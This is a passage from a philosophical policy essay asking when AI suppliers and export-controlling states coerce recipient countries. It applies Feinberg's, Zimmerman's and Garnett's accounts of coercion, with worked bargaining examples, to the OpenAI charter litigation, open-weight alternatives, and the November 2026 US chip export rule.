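Few uses of AI are like this yet. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that many standard uses of AI are not currently necessary for securing human rights, though they think this could change, partly because our idea of a decent minimum rises with technology. The claim covers only what meets the need. If a supplier's AI discovers a cure for a common fatal disease, poor patients may have a claim to the cure, but it doesn't follow that their government has a claim to the model that found it, let alone to the frontier chips needed to train a rival model. The claim also ends once people's basic needs are met, so a rich state that wants more compute can't use this argument.

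The usual objection is cost. Supplying one more country costs only 2 in the worked example, but that leaves out the cost of developing the technology, and a company might never have built its product if it had to give it away. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that we should compare the cost with the good it does. Others, such as the philosopher Richard Miller, hold that the absolute size of a sacrifice also matters, however much other people would gain.

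This objection weakens as suppliers get richer. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so wealthy that 0.1% of its output would give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life, and they think it crucial that such a state give at least that much. We are a long way from this. By their calculation, paying everyone $40,000 a year out of 5% of world output would require a world economy 50 to 75 times its 2017 size.

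### Justice across borders

Some philosophers think that outsiders have claims well beyond basic needs. One argument for this view appeals to luck. Nobody chooses where to be born, yet a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a high-income country, according to UNICEF figures cited by Gabriel and Kasirzadeh. If it is unfair for people to be worse off through no fault of their own, and those who can reduce the unfairness ought to do so, then suppliers of a technology that shapes people's prospects have a duty to spread its benefits.

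The other route starts from institutions. Many people think principles of justice apply within a country because its citizens cooperate under enforced rules that they can't easily escape. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the world economy has the same features. It involves cooperation on a vast scale, treaties and sanctions back up its rules, and it profoundly affects people who never chose to take part. If so, the world's poor can demand fair terms and not merely charity.

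*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI agents, which carry out complex tasks on their own, may become what John Rawls called a primary good, something that helps people whatever they want from life. Rawls thought that justice governs how a society distributes such goods. If justice also governs how the world distributes them, a middle-income country where nobody is starving might have a claim to AI that the argument from need does not support.

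Rawls believed that wealthy societies must help poorer ones establish decent institutions, but that this duty ends once they have them. Michael Blake argues that a state owes its own citizens a justification for the inequalities its property and tax laws produce, because it forces them to obey those laws. It does not force foreigners to live under these laws, so it does not owe them the same justification. Nagel adds that a state claims to make its laws in its citizens' name.

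Export controls complicate this picture because a state can use them to apply its law to people outside its borders, as when the United States stops a foreign company from selling chips to a third country. Nagel considered a similar case, immigration rules. He held that a state enforcing these rules against foreigners need only respect their basic human rights, because it does not ask them to accept the rules as their own. One could say the same about chip controls, although controls that companies abroad must obey are harder to compare with a closed border. Even if the United States owes these foreigners a justification, it might meet that obligation by explaining or lifting the control, and it would not have to give them an equal share of American AI.

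Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that today's world economy falls far short even of the weaker principles that some of these critics accept. They are probably right about countries with widespread hunger. The disagreement matters much more for a country that has met its people's basic needs and wants chips to catch up.

### A developer's promise

A supplier that otherwise owes outsiders nothing may still have made them a promise. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to using any influence it gained over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and wrote, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." According to Dennis and colleagues, Google DeepMind has a mission to ensure that AI benefits everyone. If a public commitment creates a duty to the people it names, these commitments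 give everyone a claim against the two companies. A government that controls exports made no such promise, so the claim would not bind it.

The charter doesn't specify how much anyone will get, when, or in what form. A woman whose doctor uses a drug that AI helped to discover has benefited from AI, even if she has never had access to a model. A company could therefore refuse to sell to her country and still say it had kept its promise.

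OpenAI's lawyers made a related argument when Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued the company over its turn towards profit. OpenAI (2025) told the court that its founding documents and charter stated only "general purposes", which apply to every gift a charity receives and place no special restriction on Musk's. It also cited a precedent that a promise too vague to enforce cannot support a fraud claim, but it applied this to its executives' remarks about staying a nonprofit, not to the charter.

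Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that a broad charitable purpose can be enough to create a trust, and left for trial whether Musk had attached terms to his gifts. But under the rule she applied, only certain people can sue, such as an attorney general, a trustee, a donor or someone with a special interest. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which urged attorneys general to act against OpenAI's restructuring, describes the public as the beneficiary of the company's charitable purpose, though the public apparently has to rely on an official to act.

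The trial left open what OpenAI owed. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the court dismissed his claims without ruling on whether the company had broken its mission. Murray and Andhov (2026) argue in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's purpose.

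A duty can exist even if no court will enforce it, so for the moral baseline, the vagueness is a bigger problem than the lack of a remedy. We can't measure a shortfall from an unspecified amount. OpenAI has since become more specific. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) lists among the company's goals to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI", which at least names a good and the people who should get it. But a goal is not clearly a promise, and *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) had already said that the company expects to update its positions as it learns more. A binding pledge of a fixed share of profits would support a stronger claim, depending on its terms.

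### Why the baseline stays indeterminate

Even if one of these arguments succeeds, the supplier may not owe this good to this recipient. The problem is clearest for duties to people in need, which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, using Kant's term, call imperfect. If you borrowed 50 from Ann, you have a perfect duty because you owe that sum to her. An imperfect duty can be just as serious, but you have some choice about how to fulfil it. Someone who ought to give to the poor may support a malaria charity, and the local food bank has no claim to that money.

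Say that fifty poor countries could use the basic service worth 2, and that the supplier has a duty to provide it to at least ten of them. There are several ways to work out the moral baseline for one of the fifty:

- The supplier could permissibly have chosen ten others, so this country has no claim of its own and its baseline is 100.
- Each country should have an equal chance, so this one can expect a fifth of 2, and its baseline is 100.4.
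- The supplier should start with the neediest countries, and this is one of them, so its baseline is 102.

Whether the supplier is making a threat or an offer depends on which of these is correct, and we could not settle that with more information about costs and incomes.

The supplier could also give money or vaccines instead of AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh deliberately leave the method open, and allow that ordinary sales may be enough if prices don't exclude too many people. On that view, a supplier that charges the open-market price of 3 might already be doing all it should.

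But the supplier's freedom to choose whom it helps has limits. Suppose it writes to all fifty governments and offers each the service in return for a vote. It can tell any one government that it was free to help another instead, but it can't tell all fifty, because if they all refuse, it will help nobody and fail in its duty. So the supplier is threatening the group, even if no single letter wrongs the country that receives it. To judge whether a condition is a threat, we may have to look at what the supplier offers everyone else.

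An imperfect duty can also become more definite. If an epidemic strikes one country and only one supplier has the model that can design a treatment, that supplier has little discretion left in how it meets the duty. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that suppliers may also have to do more when governments fail to do their part. Others, such as Liam Murphy, have argued that people need not do more than their fair share when others do less.

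The table below shows what would follow if each argument succeeded and the supplier's duty were definite enough to give the recipient a claim.

| Argument | What the supplier owes | To whom | Conditions that would count as threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Compensation for the risk, or a commensurate share of the gains if things go well | Everyone who bears the risk without having agreed to it | Payment or political support in return for that compensation, but probably not precautions that lower the same risk |
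| Data and labour | A fair return for contributions that nobody has properly paid for | Contributors, probably in proportion to what they gave | Any new concession in return for that overdue share |
| Severe need | Essential goods, such as life-saving medicines, until people's basic needs are met, but not frontier chips | People in severe need whom nobody else is helping | Votes, high prices or limits on AI research in return for the medicine, but not in return for chips |
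| Justice across borders | A fairer share of opportunities, which might include compute | People whom birthplace or global rules leave worse off | Terms that keep them below their fair share; on the views of Rawls, Blake and Nagel, only terms that withhold much more basic help |
| Promise | Whatever the developer promised | The people it made the promise to | Extra demands that were not part of the promise, if the developer made them and not a government |

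## Offers to a recipient with no acceptable alternative

Suppose that none of these arguments succeeds, so the supplier owes the recipient nothing, has promised it nothing, and did nothing to make it poor. The baseline for a country buying AI for the first time is then 100, and a proposal that would leave the country at 103 is an offer by any test that compares outcomes with a baseline. The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg thought such an offer could still coerce.

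### Feinberg's millionaire

Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, considers a woman whose child will die without surgery she cannot afford. A millionaire offers to pay for it if she becomes his mistress for a while. Feinberg calls the offer coercive, even though the millionaire did not make the child ill or set the price of the operation. If she refuses, he will have done no more to the child than any other rich person who could have paid and didn't. But the woman must sleep with him or let her child die, which is the same choice she would face if he held a gun to the head of a healthy child.

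One objection is that coercion takes options away, whereas the millionaire has added one. Feinberg agrees that the millionaire has added an option, and compares the woman to a train whose every open line leads to a dead end and the millionaire to someone who lays new track. But he denies that coercion must reduce a person's freedom overall, because someone can force you to do what he wants by opening a single repellent way out of an intolerable situation.

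On Feinberg's view, ordinary job offers do not coerce, because an offer coerces only if it presents an escape from something the recipient regards as a great evil. A man in New York who accepts a job in Houston for $3,000 more than he earns now is choosing between two good jobs. A college athlete offered millions to turn professional is not coerced either, however hard he finds it to say no. But if the New York job were unbearable, and the Houston job were also bad but the only way out, the Houston offer would be coercive.

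Zimmerman's measure of pressure, the gap between accepting and refusing, also has a problem here. In an example by Alan Fuchs, which Feinberg quotes, the desperate mother walks into a men's club, where the first millionaire makes his demand. A second asks only that she undress, a third asks for a kiss, and a fourth asks her to pour him a brandy because she reminds him of his daughter. In one of his illustrations, Feinberg rates how bad the child's death would be at 15 and how bad sleeping with the man would be at 10. The other ratings below are made up.

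| Demand | Cost of accepting | Gap between refusing and accepting | Both costs added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Become his mistress | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| Undress | 6 | 9 | 21 |
| Kiss him | 3 | 12 | 18 |
| Pour a brandy | 1 | 14 | 16 |

Feinberg agrees with Fuchs that the kindest man is not the most coercive, as the gap would imply. He thinks we can better judge how unwillingly the woman acts by how bad her options are in total, or by how bad the best available one is. He thinks the gap still matters if there were something shady about pouring the brandy and she later had to explain herself, because she could fairly point out how much worse the alternative was. A government that sold its vote for medicine could defend itself to its allies in the same way.

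### When is refusing unacceptable?

Feinberg judges the alternatives by how bad the recipient considers them. The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti uses an objective list of needs instead. As Kiener summarises her account, a threat coerces if it would leave someone unacceptably worse off, and the list determines what is unacceptable. She applies a similar test to voluntary choice, which implies that a worker who takes a dangerous job only because he would otherwise starve does not take it voluntarily, even if nobody has threatened him.

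The two approaches disagree about people with unusual tastes. Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, imagines someone who has always lived in extreme luxury and finds a middle income unthinkable. He thinks that threatening to reduce her to a middle income could put her in another person's power, just as a Franciscan monk's indifference to money makes him hard to control with money.

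This is plausible for individuals, but an objective test seems better for states. A government might sincerely regard second place in AI as intolerable, or just find it useful to say so. An objective test would exclude that claim unless falling behind put people's lives or basic security at risk.

Both tests depend on how badly off the recipient would be if it refused, not on how much worse that would be than accepting. For example, two countries might each have an income of 100, which an offer would raise to 103 after a price of 3 and a condition that costs them 4. The first needs 80 to feed, treat and educate its people, while the second has a larger population and needs 102. Both would gain 3 by accepting, but only the second has no acceptable alternative, because refusing would leave it with less than it needs.

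### The surgeon's fee

A man with acute appendicitis will probably die unless he agrees to an operation, for which the surgeon charges a fair price. He can't reasonably refuse. If that made his consent invalid, surgeons would wrong the patients who most needed them. Millum and Garnett say in *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive* (2019) that the surgeon does not coerce the patient into paying, provided the patient has no right to a free operation.

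Similarly, Garnett thinks a patient could justifiably reclaim a $50 bribe paid to a public pharmacist for medicine that should have been free, but not a fair $50 fee paid to a private one.

Feinberg's test seems to make the surgeon's offer coercive, since it lets the patient escape a great evil at a modest cost. His defenders can reply that this does not make the patient's consent invalid, because Feinberg holds that coercion always makes consent less voluntary but that it may still be voluntary enough to be valid. He does not think the millionaire is guilty of rape, or that a bystander could rightfully use force to stop him. He is much more willing to treat consent as invalid when the person making the offer also created the predicament.

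This reply is consistent, but it makes the charge of coercion less useful. A recipient that proved its supplier's offer coercive in Feinberg's sense would still have to show that the agreement did not bind it. Feinberg thought it was more important to know which kinds of influence invalidate consent than which to call coercion.

### Coercion as a wrong and as a bad

Garnett thinks the word covers two things. Coercion as a wrong is roughly what Wertheimer described, and it can release the victim from an agreement. Coercion as a bad is a way for someone's life to go worse, because they have to serve another person's purposes. Millum and Garnett call this second kind subjection, and say that A subjects B when three things are true:

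1. B does something because it is her only way to avoid an outcome she considers unacceptably bad.
2. A got her to do it by helping to make it her only way out.
3. A's reasons for getting her to do it are not all reasons that also move B.

Under the third condition, helping someone purely out of kindness does not subject them to the helper's will. If you are in agony and I give you my only painkiller to relieve your pain, we want the same thing. If I also want to test a new drug on you, and you don't care about the test, I subject you to my will to that extent. A surgeon who wants both to cure her patient and to earn a fee may subject the patient to her will slightly.

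Suppose a poor country cannot run its clinics without a supplier's AI model, and the supplier asks it, as conditions of access, to protect the model from theft and to vote with the supplier at the United Nations. The country may well want to protect the model anyway. The vote serves only the supplier, so the voting condition subjects the country to a foreign will much more clearly than the security condition does.

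Coercion can also be a wrong without being a bad. In another of Garnett's cases, a corrupt customs official threatens to seize a rich traveller's necktie, which would cost $110 to replace, unless the traveller pays $100. The official violates the traveller's rights, but the traveller could easily refuse. A supplier does much the same if it threatens to break its contract with a wealthy country that could buy elsewhere for slightly more.

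Millum and Garnett developed their account to settle a dispute about medical research. A company wants to test a blood pressure drug in an area where most people live on less than a dollar a day, and offers each participant about $100. The chair of the ethics committee calls the payment coercive and wants the company to reduce it. Millum and Garnett think the chair is partly right. The company violates nobody's rights, so the participants' consent is valid. But participants with no other way out of dire poverty have to serve a purpose they don't share.

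Reducing the payment would not make the recipient freer. Someone desperate enough to do degrading work for a dollar a day is as much under an employer's control as someone who would do it only for $100, and more money at least compensates for the loss of freedom. Similarly, if a country can't meet its needs on 100, raising the supplier's charge from 2 to 9 makes the country no freer and leaves it with 101 instead of 108.

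Subjection can be permissible. Millum and Garnett describe a study that gives free HIV treatment to patients who could not otherwise get it, in return for samples and data. Patients with no interest in the research take part because they would probably die without the drugs, yet the researchers seem to deserve praise. But a large overall benefit doesn't justify every condition. It would be wrong for the researchers to add a risky liver biopsy on the off chance of finding something, even if every patient still benefited overall. Likewise, a supplier can't justify a pointless condition by citing the benefits of access.

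Researchers could avoid subjecting anyone by recruiting only people with acceptable alternatives, but this would withhold the benefits from those who need them most. An AI supplier that dealt only with rich countries would have the same problem.

A sceptic may doubt that subjection is bad at all, and argue that poverty harms the participants while the company only gives them a way out. Garnett answers that being at the mercy of another person is worse than having no choice because of bad luck. That seems right about the millionaire but is harder to believe about the man who wants a brandy.

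### Can generosity coerce?

Another common worry among ethics committees is that very attractive payments distort people's judgement, so that they take risks they would reject if they were thinking clearly. The committees call this undue inducement. The bioethicist Christine Grady, quoted in *Compensation for cures*, also worries that such payments may "push people toward deception", for instance about their medical history.

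The complaint that an offer impairs someone's judgment is different from the complaint that it coerces them. The mother in Feinberg's case may reason well and still have no acceptable alternative, while the athlete may already have a good life but be too dazzled by the offer to read his contract. Millum and Garnett say there is no evidence that payment makes people decide worse, and that the existing evidence suggests the opposite. *Payment in challenge studies*, which concerns trials that deliberately infect people, adds that exaggerated fears about payment can lead researchers to underpay volunteers.

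On all of these accounts, an offer is not coercive just because it is generous. Suppose the recipient can live well on 100, and the supplier provides AI free, adds a grant of 20 and asks for a condition that costs 10. The recipient would have 120 if it accepted, and could comfortably refuse. If it could not live on 100, its need would make refusal unacceptable, and a smaller grant would only make it poorer. Ministers might still be too excited by the grant to notice what the condition costs, but more time and better information would help them more than a worse offer.

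### What refusing costs in late 2026

The main alternative to a leading supplier's model is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters so that anyone can download and run it. Suppose such a model adds 8 to the recipient's income, compared with 10 for the supplier's model, and costs 3 to run. Refusing the supplier then leaves the recipient at 105. The recipient will reject any terms that cost it more than 5, so a supplier that charges 3 can add a condition costing at most 2.

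Open-weight models are now good enough to make this a serious option. An older estimate in Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* put the best of them about 15% behind closed models in performance. By February 2026, *Beyond the Binary* described the gap as closing rapidly. Later that year, according to Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which narrowly beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a leaderboard for front-end coding. That is a narrow test, and the closed developers have since released newer models. A recipient that relies on open weights should probably expect to be some months behind.

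Many of the open-weight options are Chinese. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* describes a market of closed American models and open Chinese ones, in which DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen dominate the use of open weights. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) notes that many American companies also offer open-weight models. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) called such models an important foundation for wider access to AI. Europe has Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of some of its models.

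Governments already build on open-weight models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports on an index of government-backed projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose their method, 19 start from an open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and 4 do both.

A second supplier makes coercion harder, even if CFG is right to warn that Europe would only swap one dependency for another by adopting Chinese models uncritically. Garnett points out that a worker with two acceptable job offers is not subject to either employer, because he can turn down each in favour of the other. Similarly, a country that can choose between American and Chinese models is freer than one that can get only American models, unless the suppliers act together.

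A recipient that downloads a model for free must still pay to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, and an Nvidia H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so a single copy needs about 20 chips. Compressing the parameters to half a byte each would reduce this to about 10. Most governments could afford that, but serving millions of people would take many more chips, and smaller models may be more practical. According to the analyst firm theCUBE Research, users also need the skill to run and maintain the system, or must pay someone else to do it. A state that controls chip exports could also weaken this alternative by refusing to license them.

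China could restrict the supply of new models. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers models deployed abroad that contain restricted technology, but not access to models in China through websites, apps or paid connections. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data.

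Public consultation ran until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a state-media-affiliated account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). This suggests that Beijing wants to oversee exports more than it wants to stop them. But AsiaOne also cites a Reuters report from July that officials had discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A recipient can therefore keep using models it has already downloaded but can't be sure of getting later ones.

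The cost of refusing therefore varies a great deal from one good to another.

| Good | Closest substitute | Likely result of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| A general model for schools, offices or clinics | An open-weight model | Somewhat worse service |
| The newest closed model | An open-weight model some months later | A delay, which is usually tolerable |
| Chips for training a frontier model | Fewer or less advanced chips | No place at the frontier |
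| A treatment that only one supplier's model can design | None | Preventable deaths |

People may not need a good even if it has no close substitute. By Olsaretti's test, a country still has an acceptable alternative if it is refused frontier chips, but not if it is refused the treatment.

The newest closed model is harder to classify, because waiting for an open-weight model that can do the same things is sometimes dangerous. AsiaOne reports that models such as Anthropic's Mythos have shown how AI could make cyberattacks far more powerful. If attackers have a model that can find flaws in hospital software, a health ministry may be unable to wait several months for an open-weight model that can find them too.

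## Creating the need that the offer relieves

Feinberg's millionaire did not make the child ill. Suppose he had poisoned her and then offered her mother the antidote on the same terms. Feinberg would call both offers coercive. On Zimmerman's 1981 account, an offer coerces only if the person making it actively keeps the recipient from a better situation, so only the poisoner coerces.

### Two factories on an island

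Zimmerman wanted to explain how an offer can coerce without first deciding what anyone has a right to. He grants that Nozick's slave owner makes a genuine offer when he proposes to skip a beating. The offer is coercive because there is another starting point that the slave would strongly prefer, in which nobody owns him. Almost everyone can imagine a better starting point than their own, so Zimmerman adds two conditions:

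1. The better situation must be feasible when the offer is made, given the history, technology and economy of the time.
2. The person making the offer must be preventing the recipient from having it.

He illustrates the second condition with a kidnapping. A kidnaps Q and abandons him on an island where A owns a factory. The jobs there are much worse than those Q could get on the mainland. The next day A offers Q a job and promises that he won't starve if he takes it. B owns the island's only other factory, where the jobs are just as bad. In a second version, B reaches Q before A and makes the same offer.

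Q is equally hungry in both versions. Zimmerman thinks that A and B both exploit him but that only A coerces him. If the wage is unfairly low, A and B both wrong Q by offering it, but A also wrongs him by first making him dependent.

An offer can be coercive even if the person making it did not cause the predicament. A slave owner who did not originally enslave a man still coerces him if he stops the man from freeing himself. Coercion also doesn't require touching the victim. Someone who secretly takes the life jacket from a non-swimmer's boat, and later offers him an easy rescue in return for his life savings, coerces him.

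In the case closest to the AI trade, a man quietly buys up all the penicillin and then charges an infected patient an outrageous price. Zimmerman is inclined to say that the man coerces the patient. If an accident had instead destroyed everyone else's penicillin and the man charged the same price, Zimmerman would say that the man only exploits the patient.

The distinction also determines when someone making an offer can cite the expense of better terms as a defense. If a company merely fails to help, that expense can make better terms infeasible. A chip company, for example, can point out that selling at the cost of supply would bankrupt it. If a company is preventing something better, the losses it would suffer by allowing it don't make it infeasible, just as emancipation was feasible even though it would have cost slave owners a fortune. So a company that persuaded officials to ban a cheaper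 competitor can't defend itself by saying that competition would have ruined it.

### What it pays to block a rival

Blocking a rival is profitable because it leaves the recipient with a worse alternative to the deal. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two bargainers would agree on the deal that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. When they can divide the gains freely, for instance by adjusting a price, each side gets its no-deal result plus half the joint gain.

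In the worked example, a sale leaves the two sides with 108 between them, which is the recipient's 110 minus the supplier's cost of 2. Suppose that without a deal, the recipient could turn to a rival supplier and end up with 106, while the original supplier would have 0. The joint gain from dealing is then 2, and each side gets 1, so the recipient ends up with 107 after paying a price of 3.

Now the supplier blocks the rival. The recipient has only 100 without a deal, so the joint gain from a deal is 8 and each side gets 4. The price rises to 6, and the recipient ends at 104.

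| Situation | Recipient without a deal | Joint gain | Price | Recipient with a deal | Supplier's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival is available | 106 | 2 | 3 | 107 | 1 |
| The supplier blocks the rival | 100 | 8 | 6 | 104 | 4 |
| No rival ever existed | 100 | 8 | 6 | 104 | 4 |
| The supplier blocks the rival, but an open-weight model remains | 105 | 3 | 3.5 | 106.5 | 1.5 |

The recipient should still accept the deal, since 104 is better than 100. But if the supplier had not blocked the rival, the recipient would have had 106 even without buying from the supplier. Blocking the rival leaves the total at 108 and moves 3 from the recipient to the supplier, so the supplier could profitably spend almost 3 on lobbyists to do it. The supplier could gain the same amount by keeping the price at 3 and adding a condition that leaves the recipient 3 worse off, provided that the condition is worth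 3 to the supplier.

The figures are the same whether the supplier blocked the rival or no rival ever existed. On Zimmerman's account, then, we have to know the history of the market, not just the contract, to tell whether the supplier coerced anyone. The open-weight model limits what blocking can achieve, because the recipient can still use it instead.

Nash's solution assumes that the two sides bargain equally well. Some later models differ from it by treating the rival's offer only as a minimum that the supplier has to match. In those models, the recipient would get 106 while the rival was available, and would lose 2 instead of 3 if the rival were blocked.

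Zimmerman is also unclear about what he is comparing the better situation with. His final definition compares it with the recipient's position before the offer, which is 100 here, but elsewhere he compares it with the terms on offer. The two comparisons give different answers if the supplier blocks the rival and then sells at cost. The recipient ends at 108, more than it would have had with the rival in business. It has lost a choice of suppliers but no income, and it seems wrong to say that the supplier has coerced it into a bad bargain.

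### Objections to the account

Lawrence Alexander argued in 1983 that Zimmerman cannot specify which better situations count. According to an encyclopedia entry on Zimmerman's article, Alexander pointed out that capitalists could give all their capital to the workers. The workers would presumably prefer this, and the capitalists "prevent" it by keeping the capital, so on Zimmerman's account essentially every wage offer would be coercive. By the same reasoning, a chip company would coerce every customer it charged for chips.

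The natural reply is that a company that keeps its own chips is only declining to help. Zimmerman distinguishes between preventing people from doing something and failing to help them do it, but he is not confident about applying the distinction. He mentions a group in Youngstown, Ohio, that tried to buy a steel plant that its owner had decided to close. A study had found the business essentially viable, but nobody would provide the capital. He leaves open whether those who controlled the capital prevented the workers from running the plant or simply failed to help them.

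An owner who keeps his capital relies on the police to stop other people from taking it, and that looks like active prevention. If we still describe him as merely not helping, it is probably because we think the capital is rightfully his, and Zimmerman hoped to do without judgements of that kind.

An editor of the journal that published his article made a similar point with two stories about a car. In the first, Q saves up and buys a car that he needs to earn a living. P steals it and offers to return it if Q will do an unpleasant job. That is plainly coercive. In the second, Q stole the car from P, who owns many. Years later P finds it, takes it back and makes the same offer. P deprives Q of the car in both stories, but in the second he is entitled to take it.

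Zimmerman says he is not sure about the second story, and a few intuitions may have to give way if his theory explains well enough why coercion is wrong. His doubt is hard to share, because most people would think that P may decide on what terms to lend his own car.

Zimmerman's own example of two prosecutors suggests another way to handle justified prevention. Prosecutor A has a strong case against a man for trafficking heroin and charges him. A later thinks of letting the man plead guilty to possession in return for evidence against his accomplices. Prosecutor B has a weak case and brings the same charge to frighten the man into pleading guilty to a lesser offense. Zimmerman thinks that only B's offer is coercive, because only B brought the charge in order to make the man vulnerable. He does not know whether an offer must always involve such an intention to be coercive.

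Whether an offer is coercive may not determine whether the resulting deal is binding. Zimmerman accepts that if a drowning man promises a passer-by his life savings for rescuing him, the promise is probably as void as one made to the person who threw him in. A country facing a supplier like B, the second factory owner, might therefore have as good a reason to disown the deal as a country facing a kidnapper.

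### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the November 2026 rule

US chip controls fit Zimmerman's account better than most commercial cases do, because they stop sales that both the buyer and the seller want. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers, and controlled the parameters of some AI models. *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while ensuring access for those willing to accept safety and security measures.

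Exporters did not have to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025. That month, after industry and American allies protested, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It was not formally repealed until November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule therefore never cut any country off, but anyone planning a data centre in early 2025 had to allow for it.

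The rule that repealed it also imposed new controls. It took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after its release. BIS invited comments until 19 January 2027 but, Johnson reports, did not seek any beforehand.

Part of the rule applies worldwide. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide substantial computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H200 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

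The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to anyone in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes the official reason that these five countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Diversion means that chips sold to a buyer in one country end up with a forbidden buyer in another. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop Chinese and other restricted users from getting around existing controls through data centres in third countries.

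There is evidence of chip diversion in Southeast Asia. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspectors. Officials who raided its Indonesian subsidiary found unused server racks with the chips missing, which suggests that the chips had never been installed. Malaysia was checking whether companies had re-exported chips, and a Thai vice minister said that Thailand did not want to be a hub for sending them on to China.

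The case for including Brazil is harder to assess. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) objects that the rule groups Brazil with four Southeast Asian hubs without explaining why. It suggests that the reason is a project under construction at the port of Pecém. If the worry is that a data centre there would serve a Chinese company, the worldwide part of the rule may already cover that case.

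Other criticisms concern the government's motives. Reuters reported in *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (Straits Times, 2026) that the rule came out as President Trump left for a meeting with Xi Jinping, and that he often makes punitive threats about technology before such meetings. Reuters also described the Commerce Department as "scrambling" to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before.

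The exemption for American companies raises a further suspicion, because an American firm in Malaysia can buy chips without a licence but its Malaysian competitor can't. A defender can reasonably argue on security grounds that Washington finds it easier to investigate and punish companies based at home, but the exemption also gives American firms a commercial advantage.

The recipients have a lot at stake. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and analysts warn that closer scrutiny could slow the industry's growth.

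### Is a control prevention?

Nvidia owns the chips and would like to sell them, but the US government forbids it to do so without a licence. The government might argue that, like the second factory owner, it is only declining to share American technology. This argument would be more convincing if the government owned the chips.

The argument is stronger if we treat the government and Nvidia as a single supplier, because a supplier that keeps its own goods is only declining to help. But the controls also prevent some sales between other companies. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule keeps the worldwide scope of an earlier provision covering certain chips made abroad. The new licence requirement also applies to transfers within the five countries, so a Malaysian company may need American permission to sell its chips to another Malaysian company.

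A situation without the licence requirement was also feasible, because buyers in the five countries did not need these licences before 19 November. If the US now offered to lift the requirement in return for a concession, the offer would meet both of Zimmerman's conditions.

A licence requirement is not yet an offer, and officials may approve most applications. Some of the measures that accompany it are more like ordinary threats. According to Stan, Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or further licence rules. A government that polices its data centres to avoid those penalties is responding to pressure, even if it should have been policing them already.

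### When security answers the charge

Security can be used to answer the charge of coercion in two ways. On Wertheimer's moralised account, if the US is entitled to keep chips from a buyer who would pass them to a hostile army, that buyer has no claim to them. Its baseline is having no chips, so letting it have them on safe terms is an offer. On Zimmerman's account, the control may still be coercive but justified, like the prosecutor's strong case or perhaps the return of a stolen car. People could therefore agree on the policy while disagreeing about whether it is coercive.

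A supplier needs more than a sincere belief in some risk to justify requiring a licence for every buyer. If 1% of a country's buyers smuggle chips, the other 99% can ask why they must bear the burden, and whether inspections would work as well. Washington can answer fairly well for Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia by pointing to the evidence about Megaspeed, but its public case for Brazil is much weaker. Critics can also point out that in January 2026 BIS agreed to consider licensing sales of the H200 to China itself, though a licensed sale with testing is easier to monitor than a smuggled one.

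As with Zimmerman's prosecutors, we can ask whether the supplier would have imposed the control even if it had nothing to gain from lifting it. Governments rarely reveal this, but their later behaviour gives some evidence. A government that cares about security should relax the control if the other country eliminates the risk and offers nothing else, and keep it if the country offers a large concession but leaves the risk as it was.

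### Selling the way out

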